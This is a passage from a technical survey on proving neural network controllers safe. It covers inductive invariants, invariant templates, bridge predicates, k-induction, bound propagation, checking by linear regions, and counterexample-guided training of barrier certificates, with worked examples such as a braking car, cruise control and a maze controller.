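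2. It cuts the input space into tiles that do not overlap, so that each tile gives a linear query that an ordinary verifier accepts.
3. The verifier nnenum lists all the regions in which the network violates the linear version. Within each region, the ReLU network computes a single linear function.
4. An SMT solver tests the exact, curved condition in each region. Because the network is linear there, the formula has only as many variables as the network has inputs, which is two for cruise control. The solver discards regions that violate only the approximation.

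For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, the algorithm always gives the right answer eventually, though its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, it took 87 seconds with the coarsest approximation and 228 seconds without approximation. Teuber and colleagues also gave the whole problem to general SMT solvers. Z3 returned "unknown" after 510 seconds, and cvc5, dReal and MathSAT timed out after 12 hours.

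### Networks that left their envelopes

The check showed this cruise controller was unsafe. It chose a forbidden action on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations started from some of those inputs ended in a crash. In one case, the gap was about 5 and the closing speed about 25. At that speed, full braking needs a gap of 3.125, but one 0.1-second control interval without braking leaves only 2.5. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions the check had found. They could then prove it safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller has to brake.

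For aircraft collision avoidance, Jeannin and colleagues had already published an envelope and a dL proof, so there was no need to find a new invariant. The networks each have six hidden layers of 45 neurons and advise a pilot to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the networks advised the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The two positive results do not show that the networks warn the pilot when they should, because the analysis left out the advice "clear of conflict". A partial search also found counterexamples for these two networks when the intruder was climbing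 or descending.

A third controller steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The Zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing, but the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training drew gusts uniformly at random, so dangerous sequences of gusts rarely occurred.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car on a single-lane highway. Their invariant requires the controlled car to stop at least a car's length behind the point where the car in front stops, even if its own brakes work only at their guaranteed minimum and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Their first network produced 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions gave 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

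Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations starting in those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. A few contradicted the proof, since the car crashed even when it braked fully. The researchers traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, full braking prevented the crash, but the network's own choice still led to one in almost all of these cases.

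"Brake" also meant different things in the written specification and the simulator. In the simulator's original setting, the action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to change the network's actions before the proof could apply to it.

### Boxes and polyhedra

When nobody can derive a formula, an engineer can use a template. The template's form limits what the search can find. To show how much with the car example, we assume that the car's speed never exceeds 20 m/s and that the controller can brake at any moment.

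A box gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. With n variables it has 2n blanks, and verifiers handle boxes easily, but a box cannot express that the permitted speed depends on the position. If a box contains a moving car, it also contains a car moving at the same speed at the furthest permitted position, which leaves the box at once even under full braking. So no box that contains a moving car is a safe invariant.

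A polyhedron can relate variables to each other. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a template as a fixed set of directions. Each direction gives the polyhedron one flat face, and the value left to fill in is how far out that face lies. A box uses only the axis directions, and an octagon adds diagonals such as p + v. With n variables, an octagon has up to 2n² faces, or 32 for the docking spacecraft and 1,800 for Aurora's 30 inputs.

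For the car, a sloping face has the form p + kv ≤ c. Under full braking, the left-hand side changes at the rate v − 5k, so the car cannot cross the face if v ≤ 5k everywhere on it. An octagon has k = 1, so it works only up to 5 m/s. For speeds up to 20 m/s, a single face needs k = 4, which gives the invariant p + 4v ≤ 100. At 20 m/s the car must stay at least 80 m from the limit, although it can stop in 40 m. Two faces, p + 2v ≤ 100 and p + 4v ≤ 120, reduce this distance to 60 m. With n well-chosen faces, it is 40(1 + 1/n) metres.

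| Template | Invariant for the car | Distance required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Box | none that contains a moving car | – |
| One sloping face | p + 4v ≤ 100 | 80 m |
| Two sloping faces | p + 2v ≤ 100 and p + 4v ≤ 120 | 60 m |
| Four sloping faces | slopes k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 50 m |
| Quadratic | p + v²/10 ≤ 100 | 40 m |

These faces work because somebody chose their slopes to suit the brakes. If the template leaves the slopes unknown too, the program has to solve constraints containing products of unknowns, such as k times v, which is much harder than finding only the position of each face.

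### Polynomials and sums of squares

A polynomial template can describe the curve exactly. For the car, the template could be p + cv² ≤ 100, where c is unknown. Under full braking, the left-hand side falls at the rate (10c − 1)v, which must be nonnegative for every v ≥ 0. In general, this kind of condition is difficult because the program has to find coefficients for which the inequality holds at every one of infinitely many states.

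Sum-of-squares programming removes this difficulty by trying to write an expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. If the inequality has to hold only where some quantity g is not negative, the program searches for sums of squares s₀ and s₁ such that the expression equals s₀ + s₁g. For the car, g is the speed v, s₀ is 0 and s₁ is 10c − 1, which does not depend on v and is a square whenever c ≥ 0.1. The smallest permitted value, c = 0.1, gives the invariant that Quesel and colleagues derive by hand.

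For larger polynomials, the program writes the expression as zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms such as 1, x, y, x² and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers. The expression is a sum of squares if some Q has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for such a Q efficiently, but the computation grows with the size of the matrix and the number of coefficients. For the four variables of the docking problem, a polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients, and Q has 15 rows. For Aurora, a polynomial of the same degree has 46,376 coefficients, and Q has 496 rows.

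Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares, so a failed sum-of-squares search does not prove that no invariant of that degree exists. The optimiser also works with rounded numbers, so its answer is only a candidate until an exact check confirms it. If the inequality has to hold only on the border of the unknown set, the unknown polynomial is multiplied by another unknown. Engineers then usually fix one of the two, solve for the other, then swap and repeat.

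A ReLU network poses a further problem because it is not a polynomial. An engineer can treat each of its linear pieces separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of neurons. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this by learning a simpler program together with an inductive invariant for it. The network remains the controller, and the program replaces its action only when that action could violate the invariant.

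### whiRL's search for bounds on Aurora

The simplest template has a single unknown value, which a program can find by binary search. Amir and colleagues built this into whiRL 2.0 and called it invariant inference. The user specifies what the network should do and marks which inputs or outputs the search may vary. The tool then tightens or loosens a bound until the query changes from sat to unsat.

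One search concerns excellent network conditions, under which Aurora should not lower its sending rate. The earlier version of whiRL had shown that it sometimes does, so Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on how far the output can fall. The user chooses the tolerance for "excellent" delays and the precision of the answer. The search runs as follows:

1. It starts with a low bound of −M, where M is a large number, and a high bound of 0. It assumes that the output cannot reach −M.
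2. It takes the midpoint m and asks Marabou whether, under excellent conditions, the output can be m or lower.
3. If the answer is sat, m becomes the new high bound. If it is unsat, m becomes the new low bound.
4. It repeats this until the bounds are closer together than the chosen precision, and it returns the low bound.

Suppose M is 8, the precision is 0.3 and the lowest possible output is −1.3. The midpoints −4 and −2 give unsat, −1 gives sat, −1.5 gives unsat and −1.25 gives sat. The search stops after five queries and returns −1.5. The method works because lowering the threshold can only make the query harder to satisfy, so the answer changes only once. However, the published algorithm never checks its assumption about −M. If every midpoint gives sat, it returns −M without proof, so the user should check that bound separately.

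The other search finds how much packet loss makes Aurora reliably lower its rate. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, which measures loss. Marabou checks whether Aurora can fail to lower its rate when all ten recent ratios lie between a lower limit m and P. If it can (sat), the search raises m, and if it cannot (unsat), the search lowers m, until it locates the turning point to within 1. Both searches took a few seconds.

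Amir and colleagues ran the second search on several copies of Aurora that they had trained to about the same reward. Some copies failed only if the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. Whether others failed depended only on the absolute size of the ratios. The copies had therefore learned different rules despite their similar rewards.

These results are weaker than inductive invariants of the closed loop. Each query contains one copy of the network and no Next formula, so it bounds only a single decision. A limit of −1.5 on each decrease still permits a decrease at every step, which is the behaviour the earlier version found. In Aurora's specification, every state is an initial state, so the only invariant is the set of all states. To get a stronger invariant, an engineer would have to restrict where runs can start and how the internet responds.

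### When the template does not fit

A template that cannot express the right set often fails in a recognisable way. Suppose a program starts with the box p ≤ 50 and v ≤ 10 and enlarges it after each half-second step to include every state the car can reach. The position limit rises by up to 5 m each time while the speed limit stays at 10, until the box extends past 100 m. The counterexamples to induction all lie in the corner of the box where the car is both far along and fast. In other cases, the program reports that no values fit the blanks, or the set it finds leaves out some of the initial states.

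None of this shows that the controller is unsafe. To find the cause, the engineer can check whether any action could still save the system from the state in a counterexample. At p = 99 and v = 20 no action can, so the invariant must exclude this state, and the template must be able to exclude it while keeping the initial states. If full braking would still save the car but the network does something else, the engineer must check whether a run can reach that state. If one can, the controller is at fault and a better template will not help.

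When the template causes the failure, engineers usually add a term that links the variables in the corner where the problem occurs. For the car, that could be a sloping face or a v² term. A change of variables can do the same with less work. With w = v² as a variable, the invariant becomes p + w/10 ≤ 100, which is a single flat face. The engineer can also start with a lower speed limit and look for an invariant that covers only slow driving.

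A failed proof can also reveal the missing term. Quesel and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that has to stop at position S, in a model whose controller may accelerate at any time. They first remove the loop, so they don't need an invariant yet, and try to prove that the car stays safe for one round. The theorem prover leaves several formulas unproved. Some contradict the starting assumptions, and the engineer can ignore them. The remaining one is B ≥ v²/(2S − 2p), which rearranges to p + v²/(2B) ≤ S, the braking condition. The prover also produces a counterexample in which a car 23 m before the stop sign, at a speed of 986, is almost 76 m past it a tenth of a second later. The model does not rule out such unrealistic speeds.

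An engineer who can't think of a formula can ask a language model for a template or train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

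## Checking whether a candidate is inductive

The start condition and the safety condition are usually easy to check, because neither mentions the network. In the maze problem that Zhou and Tripakis study, the initial states, the candidate and the safe region are all rectangles, and a person can compare their borders by eye. Inductiveness is harder because its formula contains both the network and the environment:

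Inv(x) ∧ u = N(x) ∧ Env(x, u, x′) ⟹ Inv(x′)

Here Env is the environment's part of Next.

### Why the one-step condition is hard

An SMT solver can take this formula directly, but the network makes it very large. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through, so two layers of 56 neurons each allow up to 2¹¹² combinations of cases. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but Z3's solving time on the maze controllers still rose steeply with network size.

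Neural-network verifiers are much faster on the network itself, but they traditionally accept only separate constraints on its inputs and outputs. In the maze, the new position is x′ = x + 0.1a, which combines an input of the network, x, with an output, a. Zhou and Tripakis found that existing verifiers could not express this. They also tried to build the environment into the network as extra layers, but the verifiers did not support adding a network's input to its output. Noise is another obstacle, because a noisy environment allows many next states and a network gives only one output for each input.

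### Bridge predicates

Zhou and Tripakis therefore cut the condition in two. They introduce a formula Bridge(x, u), called a bridge predicate, and check

Inv(x) ∧ u = N(x) ⟹ Bridge(x, u)

Bridge(x, u) ∧ Env(x, u, x′) ⟹ Inv(x′)

The upper formula contains only the network, so a neural-network verifier can check it. An SMT solver checks the lower one, which contains only the environment. If both hold, the candidate is inductive, because every step that starts inside it satisfies Bridge and every step that satisfies Bridge ends inside it.

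The control envelope in the method of Teuber and colleagues also serves as a bridge. An engineer writes it by hand, and a theorem prover replaces the SMT solver. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) develops this approach with a language called Vehicle. The engineer writes the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and into code for a theorem prover.

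The simplest bridge would restrict only the action u. Zhou and Tripakis use a small counter to show why this can fail. The counter's state s runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. The controller outputs u = −1 to add one and u = 1 to reset, and it resets only at 3. The set 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive. But the strongest true statement about u alone is "u is −1 or 1", so every bridge over u alone allows s = 3 with u = −1, which leads to 4. A bridge over both variables can exclude that combination by requiring that either 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and u = −1, or s = 3 and u = 1.

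The toy system x′ = 1.5x + u has the same difficulty. For the candidate |x| ≤ 1.5, the controller's output u covers the whole range from −1 to 1. Even if the bridge also includes |x| ≤ 1.5, the SMT solver has to consider every pairing of x and u within those limits. The term 1.5x can reach 2.25 and u can add 1, so the best bound is |x′| ≤ 3.25, and the check fails because 3.25 exceeds 1.5. This worst case pairs x = 1.5 with u = 1, but the controller outputs −1 at x = 1.5, so the next state is 1.25.

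### Splitting the candidate

To keep some of the connection between x and u, Zhou and Tripakis cut the candidate into pieces and bound the action separately on each one. With cuts at −1, 0 and 1, the toy candidate has four pieces:

| Piece | Action u | 1.5x | Bound on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 ≤ x ≤ −1 | 1 | −2.25 to −1.5 | −1.25 to −0.5 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 1.5 |
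| 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 0.5 to 1.25 |

Every bound lies within 1.5 of zero, which is all the check requires, so the candidate is inductive. The bounds on the middle pieces are still loose. For example, from 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 the system actually moves to a state between 0 and 0.5.

A person would choose these cuts by looking at where the controller changes its behaviour. The published algorithm needs no such insight. It keeps a list of pieces, which at first contains only the whole candidate, and repeats the following steps:

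1. Take a piece from the list and let the neural-network verifier bound the action on it.
2. Ask the SMT solver whether every step from the piece, with any action within the bounds, ends inside the candidate. If so, add the piece and its bounds to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, ask whether every such step ends outside the candidate. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither holds, cut the piece at its midpoint and put the parts back on the list.

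When the list is empty, the candidate is inductive, and the algorithm has also built the bridge. On the toy example, the algorithm cuts the candidate at 0 and then at −0.75 and 0.75. For the piece from 0.75 to 1.5, the action lies between −1 and −0.75, so x′ lies between 0.125 and 1.5, which is inside the candidate.

Step 3 lets the algorithm disprove a candidate. A failed check in step 2 does not disprove it, because the bounds may be too loose. But if a whole piece leaves the candidate under every action within the bounds, it also leaves under the controller's real action. For the false candidate |x| ≤ 2.5, five halvings lead to the piece from 2.34375 to 2.5. The action there is −1, so the next state is at least 2.515625, and the algorithm stops.

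The algorithm may also run forever. This can happen in a noisy environment, where a candidate fails if any state in it has even one permitted next state outside it, but step 3 requires a state whose permitted next states are all outside. Suppose the toy system's growth factor can range from 1.4 to 1.6 and the candidate is |x| ≤ 1.8. From x = 1.8 the next state lies between 1.52 and 1.88, so the candidate is not inductive. But every state in it has a permitted next state inside it, so step 3 never succeeds and the algorithm keeps cutting.

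### The maze experiment

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves through a plane. A run starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and the object must stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. They chose a slightly smaller rectangle by hand as the candidate, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. They used it for nine controllers, which ranged from two layers of 32 neurons to two layers of 1,024. They compared their algorithm with a single query to Z3, running both on a computer with a consumer graphics card.

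| Network | Single query | Split query | Rectangles examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | 49 | inductive |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | 33 | inductive |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 s | 160 | not inductive |
| 2 × 512 | over 1 hour | 3.04 s | 241 | inductive |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 s | 153 | inductive |

The time for the split query depends more on how many rectangles the algorithm examines than on the size of the network. The largest controller took less time than the controller with half its width. In a second set of tests with noise, Zhou and Tripakis trained new controllers, and the same rectangle was inductive for all nine. The split queries took between 0.4 and 5.2 seconds, while the single query timed out for every network of size 2 × 56 or larger.

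The algorithm halves every side of a rectangle at once, so the number of parts doubles with each added dimension. The maze has only two state variables, which gives four parts. The same step would give 16 parts for the docking spacecraft and more than a billion for Aurora's 30 inputs. The candidates also have to be boxes or unions of boxes, because the neural-network verifier accepts only those shapes.

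### Looking at k steps

A candidate can fail the one-step check because of states that no run ever reaches. k-induction, which Amir and colleagues used on Aurora, excludes some of these by requiring k consecutive good states before the bad one. To prove that a property P always holds, the solver checks

Init(x₁) ∧ Next(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ⟹ P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ)

P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ∧ Next(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ⟹ P(xₖ₊₁)

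The upper formula covers the first k states of every run, and the lower one covers all later states. With k = 1, the two formulas are the ordinary start and inductiveness conditions.

Suppose the counter also adds one at each step when it is outside its normal range. The property "s is never 6" is then true but not inductive, because 5 leads to 6. With k = 2, the solver still finds the counterexample 4, 5, 6. With k = 3, it finds none, because no state leads to 4 (3 leads to 0). The first three states of a run are 0, 1 and 2, so the property holds. A person who notices that s stays between 0 and 3 can prove the same thing with k = 1.

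More steps do not always help. In the toy system, no k is large enough to prove |x| ≤ 3 directly, so somebody has to propose a smaller set. If a run starts slightly above 2, its distance from 2 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so it can stay inside the set for as long as the query requires and then leave. For example, a run from 2.02 reaches 2.77 after nine steps and 3.15 after ten, so the check fails for k = 10.

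Solving takes longer as k grows because the query contains a copy of the network for each step. Aurora's network has 48 hidden neurons, so the k = 5 query, which took 4.5 hours, has 240. Amir and colleagues warn that this copying can increase the running time exponentially. To reduce the search, they tighten the bounds on the neurons and require any measurement that appears in consecutive inputs to have the same value in each.

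The same idea works for barrier certificates. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the certificate B to rise temporarily. B must be at most 0 on initial states and above (k − 1)ε on unsafe ones, for some ε > 0. Each step may raise B by at most ε, and after k steps B must be no higher than where it began. So with k = 3 and ε = 0.1, B can rise from 0 to at most 0.2, and every unsafe state has a value above 0.2. The solver now has to reason about the environment model applied k times. If the model is quadratic, three steps give a polynomial of degree 8.

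If B can be any function, the extra steps do not make more systems provable. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, cite a standard result that a safe system has a certificate for every k, including k = 1. A larger k may allow a simpler certificate, which is easier to find, but it makes the query longer.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

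Verifiers can now handle much of the difficulty that led Zhou and Tripakis to split the formula. Their method already used the bounding engine of the verifier α,β-CROWN, but only on the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the current version, puts the controller, the environment and the certificate into one computation graph, a chart of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and sines. The tool then tries to prove that the final value F(x) is positive for every x in a box. Noise becomes an extra input with its own range.

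Its main technique, linear bound propagation, replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it. The tool works back from the output to the input, combining these lines into a single linear bound on F. A linear function takes its smallest value over a box at a corner, so the tool can compute that value directly.

The toy system shows why this is better than keeping separate intervals. Its controller is u = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1. For |x| ≤ 1.5, the input 1 − x of the first neuron lies between −0.5 and 2.5. The line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range is (5/6)(1.5 − x), and the curve never rises above it. The second neuron's output is never below 0. Inserting both bounds gives

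x′ ≤ 1.5x + (5/6)(1.5 − x) − 0 − 1 = (2/3)x + 0.25

The largest value, at x = 1.5, is 1.25, which is also the true maximum. The lower bound is −1.25 by symmetry. A single pass therefore proves the candidate inductive without any cuts. The method succeeds because it keeps x as a variable, so the controller's −(5/6)x can cancel part of the environment's 1.5x. Passing plain intervals through the neurons would give only |x′| ≤ 3.75.

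On larger problems the linear bound is often too loose, so α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It splits the box in two, where the straight lines fit better, bounds F on each half, and keeps splitting the halves it cannot yet certify. Each split divides either the longest side or the one that most affects the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before computing any bounds, the tool searches for a counterexample by following the gradient of F downhill, because a bad candidate often has violations that are easy to find. If time runs out before it certifies every box or finds a violation, it returns "unknown".

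The tool accepts only boxes as input regions, so an engineer has to rewrite a candidate whose border is curved. For the braking car, the engineer would choose a box of positions and speeds that contains the candidate, then ask the tool to prove that for every state in the box, either p + v²/10 is above 100 or the next state satisfies the braking condition. States outside the candidate meet the first condition, so they need no further proof. Li and colleagues warn against the simpler check that a certificate decreases throughout the box, because that check is likely to fail even for a valid certificate.

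It also helps to choose a candidate whose next states all stay some distance inside its border. For the toy candidate |x| ≤ c, the gap between the border and the furthest next state is 0.5c up to c = 1 and 1 − 0.5c above it. The gap is widest at c = 1 and disappears at c = 2. α,β-CROWN's interface takes only strict inequalities, so the check would fail for |x| ≤ 2 even though that candidate is inductive.

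### Listing every linear piece

A ReLU network is linear within each flat-sided region of its input space, so an exact checker can list all the regions and test them one by one. The toy controller has three regions, with borders at −1 and 1. The next state x′ is also linear in each region, so the checker only needs to test the endpoints of the part of the candidate |x| ≤ 1.5 that lies in each region. These endpoints, −1.5, −1, 1 and 1.5, lead to −1.25, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.25, which are all within the candidate, so it passes.

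*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to check Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks. The program starts in one region, crosses each of its faces into the neighbouring regions and continues until it has found them all. Each deeper layer only subdivides the regions of the layer before it, so processor cores can work on separate regions in parallel. To check that V is positive away from the goal, the program needs to evaluate V only at the corners of the regions. The gradient of V is constant within a region, so when the program checks that V decreases, the only nonlinear part is the motion of the system, which it bounds with linear bound propagation and further cuts.

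*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* uses related geometry for systems in which the network is part of the environment model, where it adds a learned correction to a standard model.

A checker has to test the places where regions meet as well as the regions themselves. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, consider the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 for a system with ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, where the controller may choose any u. The controller can keep the system inside by pushing hard to the left on the upper right edge and hard to the right on the upper left edge. But at the top corner, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the controller does, so the system leaves the diamond. A checker that tested only the edges would accept this false invariant. Zhang and colleagues therefore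 check the intersections too. To save time, they consider only regions on the border of the set and use interval bounds to discard most of the others.

Yarbrough and colleagues can skip the intersections because the controller in their problem is fixed, and they assume the resulting motion is smooth. That assumption excludes ReLU controllers, and the controllers in their tests use the smooth function tanh.

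### How large a system current tools can check

The number of regions is hard to predict from the number of neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues report that a network with eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons had 734 regions in the domain they examined, while one with the same number of inputs and two layers of 256 neurons had 6,370,164. Their program listed the larger network's regions in just under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, while two competing programs had not finished after an hour. They tested only the listing of regions, so the result does not show that anyone can prove stability for a controller of that size.

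For complete proofs the sizes are smaller. Yarbrough and colleagues gave finished Lyapunov functions to Hyperlyve and to the two verifiers that came first and second in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
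| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic in a network | 6 | 21.8 s | over 1 hour | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic in a network | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 s |

The robot arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons. The systems with more than four variables have no neural controller. All the Lyapunov functions are piecewise linear, the kind Hyperlyve was designed for, so the comparison provides less evidence about smooth ones. Each proof also leaves out a box extending 10⁻⁶ from the goal in each direction, because rounding makes the condition impossible to check there.

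A badly wrong candidate is much quicker to refute than one that is nearly right. All three tools found a counterexample to an early, poor Lyapunov function for the robot arm within three seconds. For a later one that was nearly right, Hyperlyve needed 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN 53 minutes and Vibecheck more than an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, so although one bad state is enough to refute a wrong candidate, no method can confirm every correct one quickly unless P = NP.

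Special structure can raise these limits greatly. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The toy system is monotone, which is why checking the border c was enough to decide whether |x| ≤ c was inductive. Even with thousands of variables, the upper corner of a box leads to the highest next state, so simulating one step from that corner gives an upper bound on the next states from the whole box. With this method they certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where other methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The method requires that any state above an unsafe state also be unsafe. A person must also know that the system is monotone, usually from the physics, because the solver does not establish this.

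### Reading a counterexample to induction

When a check fails, the solver returns a state x inside the candidate and a next state x′ outside it. The engineer has to find out whether the controller or the candidate is wrong, and can start by simulating the system forwards from x.

Suppose the toy candidate is |x| ≤ 2.5 and the solver returns x = 2.45 and x′ = 2.675. One step later the system is at 3.0125, beyond the safety limit of 3, so no valid invariant can contain 2.45. If runs start within 0.5 of zero, none can reach 2.45, and the engineer should shrink the candidate to exclude it. If the specification also allowed runs to start at 2.2, the system would go from 2.2 to 2.3, then to 2.45, and two steps later past the safety limit. The controller would be unsafe, so no candidate could prove it safe.

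The simulation may also stay safe. In the maze, a gap of 0.03 separates the candidate's right-hand border from that of the safe region, so the object could cross the candidate's border and return without leaving the safe region. If a run can reach x, it can also reach x′, so the candidate is too small. The engineer should enlarge it to include x′ and the states that follow. If no run reaches x, enlarging the candidate, shrinking it or using k-induction may work.

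To find out whether a state is reachable, an engineer can search for a run that leads to it from an initial state, or use reachability analysis to show that no run gets there within a given number of steps. Neither method always gives an answer.

A controller may be safe even if the solver refutes its candidate invariant. The algorithm refuted the rectangle for the maze controller with two layers of 128 neurons, but NNV and JuliaReach both appear to have proved this controller safe for 50 steps, because the failures that Zhou and Tripakis list from their 50-step tests with these tools all involve other networks. This suggests that the problem was the rectangle rather than the controller. Zhou and Tripakis used the same rectangle for every network to make the comparison fair, and they did not look for another. They write that their tool verified safety in all the tested scenarios, but it did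 not do so for this controller, and whether the controller stays safe after step 50 is unknown.

The algorithm returns a rectangle of bad states, so an engineer could cut it out of the candidate and try again. Other states may then lead into the gap, so the check has to be repeated. In the toy system, this process never ends. If the engineer starts with |x| ≤ 2.5 and each time removes exactly the states that leave the current candidate, the border moves to 2.333, 2.222, 2.148 and so on, covering a third of the remaining distance to 2 in each round. After a few rounds, a person can see that the border is approaching 2 and propose |x| ≤ 2, or a smaller set that leaves some margin.

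## Learning candidates from counterexamples

A program can take over the engineer's routine of reading a counterexample and correcting the candidate. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes candidates and a verifier returns any violation as new data. Abate traces the method to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who used it in 2006 to complete unfinished programs.

### The loop on the toy system

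The loop has four steps:

1. Sample some initial states, some unsafe states and some single steps of the system, each a pair of a state x and its next state x′.
2. Choose the numbers in the template so that the candidate satisfies the start, safety and inductiveness conditions on the sample.
3. Ask the solver for a violation of any condition, anywhere in the state space.
4. If there is none, stop, because the candidate is an invariant. Otherwise add the violation to the sample and go back to step 2.

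For the toy system x′ = 1.5x + u with the template |x| ≤ c, a learner could start from c = 3, the largest safe value, then lower c by 0.5 after the first failure and double the step after each later one. With c = 3, the solver returns the state 3, which moves to 3.5. With c = 2.5, it returns 2.5, which moves to 2.75. With c = 1.5, it finds no violation, because every state in the set moves to within 1.25 of zero, and the loop stops.

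The step from 2.5 to 2.75 rules out every set that contains 2.5 but not 2.75. The learner can either exclude 2.5 or include 2.75. Here it has to exclude 2.5, because 2.75 leads to 3.125, which is unsafe.

Whether the search ends also depends on how the learner chooses its next candidate. A learner that removes only the states that leave the set never finishes, but one that tries the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 3 would propose 1.75 and succeed immediately.

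### Training a neural certificate

A neural network can replace the template. The toy candidate is already a very small one, since |x| − c equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − c. There, c is the only adjustable number. In a full neural certificate, training adjusts every weight by gradient descent on a loss, which measures how badly the current function violates the conditions on the sample. For a barrier certificate B in discrete time, the loss can have one term for each condition:

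- start: the average of ReLU(B(x)) over the sampled initial states, where B should be at most 0;
- safety: the average of ReLU(m − B(x)) over the sampled unsafe states, where B should be positive and m is a small margin;
- inductiveness: the average of ReLU(B(x′)) over the sampled steps that start where B(x) ≤ 0.

A sample that satisfies its condition adds nothing. With c = 2.5, the step from 2.5 to 2.75 adds 0.25 to the sum used to compute the last average.

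In continuous time, the last condition concerns the rate at which B changes on the border B(x) = 0, and a random sample almost never lies exactly on the border. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, therefore applied the condition to a belt of states where B is close to zero. They found that if the loss only penalises errors, training can stop when every sample is barely correct, which leaves a candidate that the solver easily refutes. Training can also reduce the belt's penalty to zero by changing B until no sample lies in the belt. To address the first problem, they added a small reward for satisfying a condition by a margin, and capped it so that one condition's reward could not outweigh the other conditions. In the belt, they replaced the penalty with a reward for samples where B falls, so that emptying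 the belt no longer lowered the loss.

The network also has to be one the solver can check. Peruffo and colleagues used neurons that raise their input to a power, because the whole network is then a polynomial, which the solver Z3 can handle. Two layers of squares give a polynomial of degree 4, so they alternated such layers with linear ones to keep the degree low. They avoided ReLU because the continuous-time condition needs the derivative of B, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. A discrete-time condition compares only B(x) and B(x′), so ReLU works there, and verifiers such as Marabou are well suited to it. Distillation can also limit the solver's work. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as an extra phase that simplifies the trained network before the check.

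### From barrier certificates to Fossil and neural proofs

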